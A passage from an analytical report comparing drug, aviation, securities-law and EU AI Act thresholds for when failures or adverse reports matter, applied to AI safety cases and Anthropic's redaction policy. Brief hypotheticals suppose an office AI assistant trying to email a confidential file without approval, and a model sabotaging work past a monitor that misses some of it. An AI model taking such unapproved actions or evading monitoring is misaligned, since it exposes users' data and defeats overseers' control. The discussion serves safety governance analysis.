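A developer could write an equivalent list of expected failures by combining the drug rules with the advance statements that the Gemini reviewers asked for and the Defeater Cards of Gohar and colleagues. The statements and the cards each supply part of the list, but neither specifies which failures a developer may treat as expected.

For the office assistant, an entry might read, "tries to email a confidential file outside the firm without approval; the monitor blocks it; three times in 100,000 sessions". Another blocked attempt would then be expected. An attempt that got past the monitor would be unexpected because it is more severe, and a rise to 30 blocked attempts in 100,000 sessions would also be unexpected. The entry "may behave unpredictably" would be unacceptable, as "infections" is for a drug. A failure seen only in another company's model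 would not be listed, just as a reaction known only for a drug's class is not.

The hardest requirement to apply to AI models is that someone has already observed the reaction with the same active substance. A drug's molecule stays the same from one trial to the next, but a developer may retrain its model every few months. If the retrained model counts as a new substance, its list of expected failures starts empty and every serious failure is unexpected. If it counts as the old one, the developer can excuse a failure in the new model because an earlier model failed in the same way.

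## Aircraft: unsafe conditions and numerical risk limits

When airlines report a fault in a type of airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) often estimates how many people the fault would kill if nobody corrected it, and compares the estimate with a numerical limit. This approach suits airliners because many nearly identical aircraft fly millions of hours. The estimate is less reliable when it depends on something nobody has measured, such as how pilots will react to a fault that few of them have encountered.

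### When a fault becomes an unsafe condition

The FAA can issue a legally binding airworthiness directive that orders owners to correct a fault. Under Part 39 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists in the product and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. A badly designed bolt that works loose may be a problem in every engine of that type, whereas a spanner that a mechanic leaves in one engine probably endangers only that engine.

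Part 39 doesn't specify how dangerous a condition has to be. The equivalent EU rule, 21.A.3B, also requires two findings, and guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, defines an unsafe condition in more detail. A condition is unsafe if there is factual evidence that an event may occur that would kill people, seriously injure someone on board, greatly reduce safety margins, or overload the crew so much that they could not be relied on. The evidence can come from service, analysis or tests, so nobody needs to have been hurt. A condition also qualifies if it poses an unacceptable risk to people outside the aircraft or disables something meant to help people survive an accident, such as an escape slide.

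EASA's definition excludes a dangerous event on board if someone shows that its probability is within the limit that applied when the regulator certified the aircraft.

### How six overheated pumps can contradict a certificate

Before a new type of airliner enters service, its manufacturer must show that any failure that would cause a crash is extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Like the top claims of AI safety cases, this claim involves a rate too low for a fleet to test directly, so reports from service usually count against the smaller claims that support it.

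Take an invented fuel pump. The manufacturer argues that:

- the pump overheats at most once in 10 million flight hours;
- the crew fails to switch off an overheated pump in time in one case out of ten;
- one such failure in ten starts a fire that brings down the aircraft.

These multiply to one crash in a billion hours. Airlines have reported six overheated pumps in 12 million hours. All six crews switched the pump off in time, and nobody was hurt.

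The manufacturer's figure implied about 1.2 reports. If that figure were right, the chance of six or more would be about 0.15%, so the first claim is almost certainly false. If the other two claims are right, the crash rate is one crash per 200 million hours, five times the certification limit.

In the US, however, such reports don't automatically reopen the certification argument. They lead to a separate calculation, using the method in the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*. A 2025 draft revision of the handbook tells engineers not to use the method to validate or invalidate an earlier certification. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review by a US scientific advisory body, raised concerns about how separate the two analyses had become in practice and recommended tools to carry the certification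 analysis over into the in-service one. Without such a link, airlines could replace every pump while the manufacturer reused the old overheating rate in its argument for the next aircraft.

### From a fault to a number of deaths

Before 2011, the FAA had no formal method for this calculation, except for engines. According to the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, a draft policy statement, engineers relied on their judgment and, very loosely, on the certification guidance.

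Now they first make a quick qualitative assessment of any report that suggests a hazard. If the danger is urgent, the FAA can issue a directive immediately and do the full analysis later. Otherwise, an engineer works through TARAM:

1. Describe the chain of events from the fault to an accident.
2. Estimate how often the fault occurs, usually by dividing the number of past cases by the hours flown. If there have been no cases, the draft handbook suggests dividing 0.693 by the hours, which gives the rate at which there was an even chance of seeing none.
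3. Multiply by the hours that the affected aircraft will fly before they retire. The result is the expected number of occurrences.
4. Multiply by the conditional probability, which is the chance that one occurrence leads to the accident.
5. Multiply by the injury ratio, the number of deaths in past accidents of that kind divided by the number of people on board.
6. Multiply by the number of people the aircraft can carry. The handbook generally ignores empty seats.

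In symbols,

expected occurrences = *F* × *U* × *N* × *T*
fleet risk = expected occurrences × *CP* × *IR* × *EO*
individual risk = *F* × *CP* × *IR*

where *F* is the frequency of the fault per flight hour, *U* the hours each aircraft flies per day, *N* the number of aircraft, *T* the number of days, *CP* the conditional probability, *IR* the injury ratio and *EO* the number of exposed occupants. Individual risk is the chance that a given person on board dies in one hour of flight.

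Suppose 400 aircraft have the pump, and each carries 180 people, flies eight hours a day, and will retire in 20 years. This example uses the draft handbook's injury ratio of 0.68 for an uncontrolled crash.

| Input | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 6 cases in 12 million hours | One overheated pump per 2 million hours |
| Remaining flight time | 400 aircraft × 8 hours × 7,300 days | 11.7 overheated pumps |
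| Conditional probability | 1/10 × 1/10 | 0.117 crashes |
| Injury ratio | 0.68 | 0.079 weighted events |
| People on board | 180 | 14.3 deaths |

A weighted event is a crash multiplied by the share of people it kills. The fleet has an 89% chance of retiring without a crash from this cause, but the 14.3 expected deaths are nearly five times the limit in the draft handbook.

This method assumes a constant rate of failure. For cracks and other kinds of wear, an engineer has to forecast failures from the age of each aircraft. The forecast also includes the chance that nobody finds a crack before it causes a failure. That chance is usually small because mechanics find most cracks in time, often by accident.

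The FAA wants best estimates at every step, unlike the deliberately cautious ones used in bounding analyses of nuclear facilities. It warns against cautious estimates because exaggerated risks could divert limited resources from real ones. But a best estimate has no built-in margin, so an error in one input can easily put the result on the wrong side of a limit.

### The limits

The 2011 handbook is still the latest publicly known final version. This table compares its limits, as the National Academies reprinted them, with those in the draft. Each row gives the level above which the guidance applies.

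| What the limit is for | 2011 handbook | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk if nobody corrects the fault | 0.02 weighted events, or 0.04 for fleets not mainly used to carry commercial passengers | 3 deaths for aircraft carrying 150 or more, otherwise 0.02 weighted events |
| Individual risk if nobody corrects the fault | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | The same |
| Fleet risk while airlines are correcting it | 3 deaths | 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events, with stricter limits after a catastrophic accident |
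| Individual risk that may require urgent action | 1 in 1 million per flight hour | The same |
| Individual risk at which the aircraft should not carry commercial passengers at all | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | The same |

The draft's two fleet limits, 0.02 weighted events and three expected deaths, are equally strict for an aircraft carrying 150 people, because 0.02 × 150 = 3. For larger aircraft, the limit on deaths is stricter. With 400 people on board, it allows only 0.0075 weighted events. A 20-seat jet could have 0.15 weighted events before expected deaths reached three, so its passengers would face much greater risks without the 0.02 limit.

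Individual risk matters most when a dangerous fault affects very few aircraft. Suppose three old aircraft each fly two hours a day, will retire in two years, and have a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours, with the same chance of a crash as the overheated pump. The fleet risk is only 0.003 weighted events, well within the limit, because the three aircraft have so little flying left. But the individual risk is about seven in 10 million per hour, seven times the limit. The overheated pump is the opposite case, with an individual risk of only about a thirtieth of the limit.

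If some flights are more dangerous than others, the engineer calculates individual risk for those flights. The aircraft must have at least ten such flights ahead of it, so that an engineer can't exceed the limit by assuming that every possible misfortune occurs on one flight.

The FAA doesn't treat any of these numbers as binding. A Corrective Action Review Board considers the result, the confidence in it, and other factors before deciding whether an unsafe condition exists. The National Academies describe a 2021 manual from the FAA's Seattle office that lets the board decide without the numbers in some cases. A foreseeable single failure that could cause a catastrophe is enough for the board to find an unsafe condition, however low the calculated risk. This rule protects against a bad estimate of how rare the failure is.

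### How long aircraft may keep flying

Once the FAA decides that a fault needs correcting, it has to decide how quickly. It can issue an emergency directive, adopt a rule immediately and take comments afterwards, or publish a proposal and wait for comments. The aircraft usually keep flying in the meantime, so TARAM also estimates the deaths expected before airlines finish the correction.

Suppose the pump's manufacturer needs a year to prepare a replacement while the FAA writes the rule, and airlines then have two years to install it. If they work at a steady pace, the average aircraft waits one more year for its replacement, so the calculation uses a total of two years. Expected deaths over that time are 1.4, below the limit of three. At that rate, they would reach three in a little over four years. The FAA calls the limit a maximum rather than a target, and wants correction "as soon as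 reasonably practical".

EASA's guidance allows a defective aircraft less flying time as the risk to it rises. If a defect creates a one-in-10-million chance of catastrophe per flight hour, the aircraft can fly another 1,500 hours on average, or about six months. At one in a million, the allowance falls to 150 hours, or three weeks. At one in 100,000, it is 15 hours, long enough to return to base. The hourly risk multiplied by the hours allowed is always 0.00015, so each aircraft takes on the same extra risk whatever the defect.

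The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a defect causes one crash per 10 million hours in aircraft carrying 180 people, with the same injury ratio as before. If each aircraft flies eight hours a day, EASA's 1,500 hours last 188 days. A fleet of 400 would reach the FAA's limit of three deaths in 77 days, and a fleet of 50 in about 610. The FAA's method is stricter for the large fleet because its limit covers the whole fleet, while EASA's scale starts from the risk to one aircraft.

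### The 737 MAX estimate

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Investigators linked the crash to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued a directive on 7 November and then used TARAM to estimate what would happen if nobody changed MCAS.

The FAA's estimate covered the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react successfully within ten seconds (Polek, 2019, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*). The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the result as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, or about 190 deaths per crash.

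A design flaw is always present, so it has no frequency. The draft handbook tells engineers to use the frequency of another event in the accident chain, which for MCAS could be a false sensor reading. If one crew in 100 failed to react in time and every such failure caused a crash, 15.4 crashes would imply about 1,540 false activations, or one for every three aircraft. The number of crashes depends heavily on the assumed rate of crew failure, since the same number of activations would cause 77 crashes if one crew in 20 failed.

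If everyone on board died in each crash, 15.4 crashes would be 770 times the 2011 limit of 0.02 weighted events. To compare individual risk with its limits, suppose each aircraft flew eight hours a day for 35 years, the retirement age that the draft handbook assumes if there is no better information. The estimate then implies about three crashes in 100 million flight hours, which is a third of the limit for ordinary correction and a thirtieth of the level at which urgent action may be necessary. On these inputs, the design clearly needed correcting, but the individual risk was not high enough under the limits to require taking the aircraft out of service.

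The FAA didn't ground the MAX when it completed the estimate in December. Aerospace America reported that FAA administrator Steve Dickson later defended that decision to Congress by saying the November directive was enough. The directive reminded pilots of the procedure for an uncommanded nose-down movement, without mentioning MCAS. It therefore depended on crews responding successfully, which the estimate had assumed they would nearly always do. The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019, three days after a second crash.

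A TARAM estimate could not have settled whether to ground the MAX. According to the National Academies review, only the administrator can ground an aircraft, and engineers rightly have no numerical threshold for doing so. The administrator can still use an estimate to judge whether a temporary measure is good enough, but this requires calculating the risk that remains with the measure in place. The draft handbook now calls for this calculation.

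The estimate was probably too low. Most of the 4,800 aircraft hadn't been built yet. If a tenth of them were flying and the crashes were spread evenly over 35 years, the estimate implied only about a 1% chance of another crash in the next three months, and less if the directive helped at all. The assumption about crews is an obvious candidate for the error, though we can't tell from the second crash alone which input was wrong.

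### What the National Academies criticised

Congress ordered a review of TARAM after the MAX crashes, and the National Academies published it in 2022 with 13 recommendations. They found that TARAM relied on engineering judgment for many conditional probabilities, then gave the board a single number with little indication of how wrong it might be. Engineers sometimes varied one input to see how the result changed, but this was optional, and they had no guidance on how far to vary it. The National Academies warned that the uncertainty could be "quite large" and recommended calculating it where practical.

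The draft handbook gives the example of a fictional aircraft whose entertainment system has had nine short circuits, one of which burned through its metal case. The engineer assumes that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrollable fire. Nobody could have measured this rate, because there has been only one burn-through. The assumption puts the fleet risk at 0.03 weighted events, above the limit of 0.02. If the engineer had assumed one in 40, the risk would have been 0.015, and the calculation would not have justified a directive.

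The review found no mechanism in TARAM for assessing how reliably pilots, cabin crew and mechanics perform in a particular situation. Nuclear engineers typically assess this by starting with a basic error rate for a task, often from simulator tests, and adjusting it for training, fatigue and stress. The National Academies recommended a broad effort to collect comparable data for aviation. For the overheated pump, this could mean measuring how often crews miss the warning at the end of a night flight, instead of assuming one time in ten.

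The National Academies note that a risk estimate is usually too low if it overlooks how failures depend on each other. If the overheated pump also damages the wiring of its own warning light, for example, crews might miss the overheating half the time, and the expected deaths would rise from 14.3 to about 71.

By the time of the review, the FAA had only one recognised expert on TARAM, and TARAM's risk limits still drew on accident data from 2002 to 2006.

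### The draft revision

The Columbian quotes what appears to be the FAA's response, in which the agency welcomed the scrutiny and said it was carefully reviewing the report. The FAA had published the draft handbook for comment by March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from MARPA, a trade association of parts makers. There seems to be no final version yet.

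The draft partly addresses the criticism about uncertainty. It recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values for inputs such as human reliability, particularly if the uncertainty is high, the outcome is severe, or the result is above two-thirds of the limit. For the overheated pump, suppose the share of crews who react too late could be anything from one in 50 to one in three. The expected deaths then range from 2.9 to 48, so the pump needs correcting on almost any assumption. The decision on the entertainment system is much less certain, because it would change if the chance of a fire were below one in 30.

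The FAA advises against setting every input to its worst value at once, because that would give the board an unrealistic worst case. This is reasonable, but varying only one or two inputs doesn't show how likely several moderate errors are to occur together. The draft stops short of the full uncertainty calculation that the National Academies wanted and provides no new data on how crews perform.

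It does add a stricter limit for cases like the MAX. If the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger airline flight, the initial response should allow at most one expected death, or 0.0067 weighted events for smaller aircraft. Assuming that a tenth of the fleet was flying and the directive had no benefit, the December 2018 estimate implies that the MAX would have reached one expected death after about six weeks and three after about four months. It would therefore have reached the new limit in January, but under the old limit it could still have been flying when the second crash happened, after three months.

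The draft also needs checking before engineers rely on it. In the entertainment example, the text gives a one-in-20 chance of a fire, but the worksheet gives one in four. The worksheet also lists 400 days for the fleet to reach its limit, while the handbook's own formula gives about 4,800.

One piece of advice in the draft could make a dangerous fault look acceptable. The draft tells engineers to test a wear analysis by applying it to the past. If the analysis predicts more than 0.5 accidents and none has happened, the draft says it is probably too cautious, and engineers should remove any excess caution they find. But if 0.5 were the correct expected number, there would still be a 61% chance of no accidents. A prediction of three would be a better reason to doubt the analysis, because if it were correct, the chance of no accidents would be only 5%.

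## Securities law: when adverse reports become material

The FAA uses numerical limits to judge how much a fault matters, but US securities law deliberately has none. A listed company makes claims to investors about its products, its sales and the lawsuits against it, and field reports can show that one of those claims is misleading. A court may then have to decide whether the reports were material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.

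Many of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which prohibits fraud in buying and selling shares. The investor must show, among other things, that the company misstated or omitted a material fact, that it did so deliberately or recklessly, and that this caused a loss. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court considered whether a small number of adverse reports about a cold remedy could be material even if they weren't statistically significant.

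### What Matrixx knew

Matrixx sold Zicam Cold Remedy, a zinc product that people put in their noses. Investors alleged that the company had hidden signs that the product could destroy the sense of smell. In *Siracusano v. Matrixx Initiatives, Inc*, Judge Tashima (2009) set out their allegations for the federal appeals court, which had to accept them as true because Matrixx had asked for the case to be dismissed before trial.

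In December 1999, a neurologist called Matrixx's customer service line and said that at least one of his patients had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam. He offered to run a study, and the employee declined. In 2002, the company's head of research told a scientist at the University of Colorado that other customers had made similar complaints since 1999 and that Matrixx had done no studies. She sent him summaries of research linking another zinc compound to loss of smell. A year later, she and her colleagues prepared a conference presentation on ten patients who had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam. Matrixx refused to let them name the company or Zicam, so the audience didn't learn which product the patients had used.

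The company then made a series of optimistic statements:

| Date | What Matrixx said | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2003 | Sales were up 163% and the brand was "poised for growth" | At least 14 complaints of lost smell, and a lawsuit filed eight days earlier |
| 12 November 2003 | Product liability claims could harm the business | A customer had already brought one |
| 7 January 2004 | Revenue would grow by more than 80%, up from an earlier forecast of more than 50% | Customers had filed two more lawsuits in December |
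| 2 February 2004 | Claims that Zicam causes loss of smell were "completely unfounded and misleading" | Matrixx had never studied the question |

The last statement was a reply to a news report that the FDA was looking into complaints. The share price had fallen from $13.55 to $11.97 after that report, and it recovered to $13.40 the day after the denial. On 6 February, a national television programme covered the Colorado patients, and the price fell 23.8% in a day.

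"Completely unfounded" is a claim about the evidence, and Matrixx had some evidence of a link between Zicam and damage to the sense of smell. The complaints didn't prove that Zicam causes this damage, so they didn't rebut the claim that it was safe. If Matrixx had said only "we have not found a link," its statement would have been much harder to contradict.

Matrixx also pointed out that nobody in its clinical trials had reported losing the sense of smell. Tashima noted that the company described these trials as testing the treatment of cold symptoms and didn't say they had examined whether putting zinc in the nose was safe. A trial can also miss a rare injury. If a spray takes away the sense of smell of one user in 1,000, a trial of 200 users has an 82% chance of producing no cases.

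### The case for a bright line

Matrixx argued that adverse reports can't be material unless they are statistically significant. By the usual convention, this means chance alone would produce at least that many reports less than 5% of the time. The trial court agreed with Matrixx and dismissed the case.

There are good reasons to want such a rule. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2011) explains that drug companies receive thousands of reports a year, and that Matrixx asked how they could guess which trivial number of complaints a court would later call important. Colds can also take away the sense of smell, so some people would lose it after using even a harmless cold remedy.

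A company often can't run a meaningful significance test on complaints. Suppose a million people use a nasal spray one winter, and 20 of them would have lost their sense of smell anyway. The company would need 29 reports to reach statistical significance at the 5% level. Suppose the spray doubles the number of cases to 40, but only a third of those patients complain to the company. It receives about 13 reports, fewer than the 20 cases expected without the spray, even though the spray has injured 20 people.

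The rule would also ignore what the reports describe. The Colorado scientist eventually treated about 65 patients who had felt an immediate, severe burning when they used the gel and then lost their sense of smell. That sequence is far more likely if the gel caused the injury than if a cold did. In the terms of I. J. Good's measure, a few reports of this kind can be stronger evidence than many reports that mention only a loss of smell some time during a cold. (Some of these 65 cases may have come to light after the statements in dispute.)

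### The total mix of information

The Court had already defined materiality in a dispute about a takeover. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and placed five nominees on TSC's board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of all of TSC's assets to National. A shareholder called Northway complained that the companies had left out facts about how much control National already had over TSC and how good the terms were.

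In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact left out by a company counts as material if it very likely *would* seem important to a reasonable shareholder who is choosing how to vote. The appeals court had included any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court found that threshold too low, because managers who feared being sued over minor omissions might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Under the Court's test, a shareholder must show that the fact would have been significant to a reasonable shareholder's decision, but not that it would have changed anyone's vote.

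The Court also described a material fact as one that significantly alters the "total mix" of information available. The same event can therefore be material to one company's investors and immaterial to another's. If the maker of the office assistant has published that its monitor misses one forbidden action in 100, investors learn almost nothing from one more miss. If it has said that the monitor never misses, the first miss could matter a great deal to them.

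The rule for nuclear facilities has a lower threshold, requiring a contractor to act if the safety analysis "potentially may not" be bounding. But that rule starts an inquiry, while materiality governs what a company tells the public. A company can look into a doubt with little effort and without alarming anyone, so it makes sense to investigate when a report might matter and disclose only when it would. Matrixx could have accepted the neurologist's offer in 1999 without having to tell investors about a single phone call.

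### Probability and magnitude

Many adverse reports matter because of what they might lead to, such as a ban or a wave of lawsuits. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with a similar uncertainty about merger talks, which can be very important to investors but may come to nothing. The Court adopted a test from an earlier case, in which materiality depends on the probability of the event and its expected magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole. A simple way to apply it is to multiply the two:

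expected effect = probability × magnitude

Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and faces two risks:

| Risk | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer wins a lawsuit over a faulty batch | 80% | $2 million | $1.6 million | 0.16% |
| A regulator bans the main product | 3% | $700 million | $21 million | 2.1% |

The ban is 13 times as important as the lawsuit by this measure, even though the company will probably lose the lawsuit and probably won't face the ban. A reasonable investor could easily ignore the lawsuit but want to know about the ban.

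The same arithmetic applies to a single report. If a doctor's letter raises the probability of a ban from 1% to 3%, it adds $14 million to the expected loss. The letter may be material even though a ban remains very unlikely.

NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* points out two weaknesses in the test. It doesn't set a threshold, so nobody can tell from the formula whether 2.1% is enough. It also requires a jury to estimate how likely an event was beforehand, when the jury may already know that it happened. Jurors who know that the regulator banned the product may find it hard to believe that 3% was ever a sensible estimate.

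Hindsight can distort damages too. *Event Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation* (2023) examines cases in which investors sue after a disaster over earlier statements that allegedly played down the risk. It argues that the fall in the share price on the day of the disaster is almost never a reasonable measure of how much those statements had inflated the price. In the example, a ban would wipe out $700 million of the company's value, but honestly disclosing the 3% risk beforehand would have lowered that value by only about $21 million. The other $679 million is a loss from bad luck, and investors would have taken that risk even with full information.

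### Why the Court refused the line

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Matrixx's rule that adverse reports are material only if they are statistically significant. According to *High Court Rejects 'Statistical Significance' as Materiality Test for Pharma Securities Fraud* (Ericson and Brandt, 2011), the Court reasoned that medical researchers and the FDA often infer that a drug caused an injury from evidence that isn't statistically significant, so a reasonable investor could do the same. Waiting for significance would also ignore the test in *Basic*, which weighs an event's probability and magnitude. For example, if there is a 20% chance that Matrixx's leading product causes lasting injuries, and this would halve the company's value, the expected loss is 10% of that value, which few investors would consider unimportant.

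Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Limited adverse-event reports can be relevant to investors, says Supreme Court* (2011) quotes the Court's warning that manufacturers need not disclose every adverse report. For reports to be material, there has to be "something more" than their existence, and it can come from their source, content and context. In this case, the reports came from specialists, some of whom knew of research on zinc, and concerned an injury that could be permanent. The product only shortened colds slightly, so customers could easily decide that it wasn't worth the risk. An equally uncertain report about a drug for a deadly cancer might not have threatened the drug's sales.

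Matrixx's own statements mattered as much as the reports. Ericson and Brandt stress that silence is not actionable unless a company has a duty to speak, and that companies can often control what they must disclose by controlling what they say. This could discourage safety disclosures, because a company that publishes a detailed safety argument gives investors more claims to test against later events than one that publishes nothing. Companies can be liable under Rule 10b-5 for a misleading safety argument, but the rule generally doesn't require them to write one.

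The decision allowed the suit to continue but didn't establish that Matrixx had committed fraud or that Zicam caused the injuries. In June 2009, nine and a half years after the neurologist's call, the FDA's *Warnings on Three Zicam Intranasal Zinc Products* told consumers to throw the products away. The agency had received more than 130 reports of lost smell, many from people who said it happened with the first dose. The FDA said only that the products "may" cause the injury, but that was enough for a warning about a cold remedy.

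### Why 5% is not enough

Accountants commonly use a rule of thumb that an error in a company's accounts is immaterial if it is below 5% of the relevant figure, such as net income. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this as a first step but says that relying on it exclusively has no basis in accounting literature or law. The bulletin is a staff interpretation, not a formal Commission rule.

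The bulletin's main argument is that a small error can change what a figure means. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $100 million, and it earns $98 million but reports $101 million. The error is only 3%, but it makes the company appear to have beaten expectations when it missed them. The bulletin also lists errors that turn a loss into a profit, hide a breach of a loan agreement, increase managers' bonuses or conceal an illegal transaction. Similarly, if an AI developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a test, reporting 51% as 49% would be a serious error despite its size.

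Small errors can also add up. Three mistakes might each overstate income by 2% and pass the test individually, but together overstate it by 6%. The SEC's staff want companies to judge each error alone and then all of them together. They don't allow companies to offset one material error with another. If a company overstates its revenue and its costs by the same large amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading.

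People who know a threshold may also be tempted to stay just below it. The SEC's staff think investors would generally care if managers deliberately adjusted earnings by just under 5%, since managers who do this presumably expect investors to notice the result. Some deliberate errors are unlawful even if immaterial, because companies have a separate duty to keep reasonably accurate books.

Companies can use judgment to excuse large errors as well as to catch small ones. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied letters between companies and the SEC about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers had called an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a large margin and in several periods. The managers usually admitted this and gave reasons. The SEC presumably asks more questions about errors that look too large to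 dismiss, so these cases probably aren't typical. But they show that dropping the 5% threshold doesn't necessarily make a company stricter.

### A deadline that starts with a decision

In 2023, the SEC adopted Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which listed companies report important events. As adopted, the item gave a company four business days to report a cyber incident after determining that the incident was material. The company had to make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. As with the 15-day limit for drug sponsors in the US, a slow decision didn't breach the four-day deadline, though the SEC could still ask whether the delay was unreasonable.

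Some companies filed under Item 1.05 before they had decided whether an incident was material. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use a different item for such reports so that investors wouldn't mistake the incidents for material ones. Early warnings are useful, but investors can't easily pick out the serious incidents if every company files under Item 1.05 to be safe. In 2025, a group of banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05.

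### Anthropic's test for redactions

AI developers face a similar question when they decide what to leave out of a public safety document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) requires the company to publish Risk Reports, which assess the catastrophic risks from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic may redact the public version, for example to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers.

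The policy calls a report "significantly redacted" if it meets two conditions. The redactions must leave out something that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" when judging the total risk, and this omission must leave someone who reads only the public version unable to meaningfully tell whether they agree with its conclusions. The first condition closely resembles the test in *TSC*, with a safety researcher in place of the shareholder, and like that test it uses "would" rather than "might".

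The second part makes the test harder to meet. Under *TSC*, an omitted fact can be material even if the shareholder could have made a sensible decision without it, but under Anthropic's test, an important omission doesn't make a report significantly redacted if readers can still assess the conclusion. Suppose a report concludes that a model is safe to use inside the company because a monitor catches nearly all sabotage. If Anthropic removes the name of the contractor that tested the monitor, a researcher probably loses nothing important. If it removes the only figure for how much sabotage the monitor misses, nobody outside can check the conclusion, and the report is significantly redacted. If it removes one of three such figures, the missing one may be important, but readers might still be able to assess the conclusion from the other two.

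A significant redaction makes a full external review compulsory only if the report also covers a "highly capable" model, which for Anthropic means one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. Other significantly redacted reports need an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one.

The balancing of probability and magnitude in *Basic* is harder to apply to catastrophic risks. If an event would kill a million people, even a one-in-a-million chance of it means one expected death. Almost any odd test result could then seem material, and readers would get the avalanche of trivial information that the Court wanted to avoid. A more useful test would be how much a fact changes the estimate of the total risk. A result that raises the estimated chance of catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 500 belongs in the public report, but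 one that raises it by only a thousandth of its previous value probably doesn't.

### Whose decision, and who can object

Materiality protects an investor's decision to buy, sell or vote. Some Zicam users lost their sense of smell, but their injuries mattered in this case because they threatened Matrixx's sales and exposed the company to lawsuits. For a larger company, the same injuries might not be material. If a $1 trillion company lost $100 million over a product that hurt hundreds of people, the loss would be 0.01% of its value. Anthropic's test is better suited to safety because its imagined reader cares about the risk itself. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, not that reader, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

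They can also decide whether the public version leaves out too much. Under the policy, a report is significantly redacted if that officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that it is. At least 200 employees see the full text and can raise concerns. Any external reviewer examines the redactions and says publicly whether any are material to its disagreements with the report. But the reviewer may become involved only after someone at Anthropic or the Trust has decided whether the redactions are significant. In *TSC*, the Court wanted doubts about whether an omission was important resolved in favour of shareholders, partly because managers control what goes into the document. Anthropic says it aims to minimise redactions, but the policy has no similar rule for doubtful cases.

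An investor who thinks a company hid something material can sue to recover money and, if the case survives a motion to dismiss, force the company to hand over documents. Anthropic's policy is voluntary and gives safety researchers no such right. Someone who bought Anthropic shares could perhaps sue over a misleading Risk Report, since Rule 10b-5 covers any security, but only over a financial loss. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, and about once a year Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its judgments were right.

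Court decisions also build on each other. *TSC* defined what makes a fact material in 1976, *Basic* extended the definition to uncertain events in 1988, and *Matrixx* applied both decisions to adverse reports in 2011. Even without a numerical threshold, a company's lawyers can compare new complaints with the facts of earlier cases and reasonably guess how a court would rule. Under Anthropic's policy, the company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, but it doesn't have to explain why it judged a report *not* to be significantly redacted. The policy also requires Anthropic to tell its board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves "a material safety risk", but doesn't define that phrase.

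Published external reviews could gradually supply examples, but later reviewers would not have to follow them. Anthropic can also change the test, with its board's approval and after consulting the Trust. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

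## AI incident laws: how much harm counts

A court deciding whether a report was material can weigh anything a reasonable investor would care about. Most AI incident laws instead list kinds of harm, and a developer that learns its system has caused one of these must tell an authority within days or hours. Such lists are reasonable for deciding whom to tell and how fast, but they are a poor guide to whether a safety argument has failed, because a harmless event can disprove one of the argument's claims, while a death may disprove none of them.

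### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
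- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions. But none of these is a serious incident unless it leads to one of the listed harms. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that accompanied the draft, gives early detection of risks as one aim of the reporting duty. Because the duty applies only after harm has occurred, it can provide early detection only for people who might be harmed after the first victim.

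Article 73, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, sets out the reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and biometrics. The provider must report an incident once it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for an infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement of laws protecting individuals. The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authorities.

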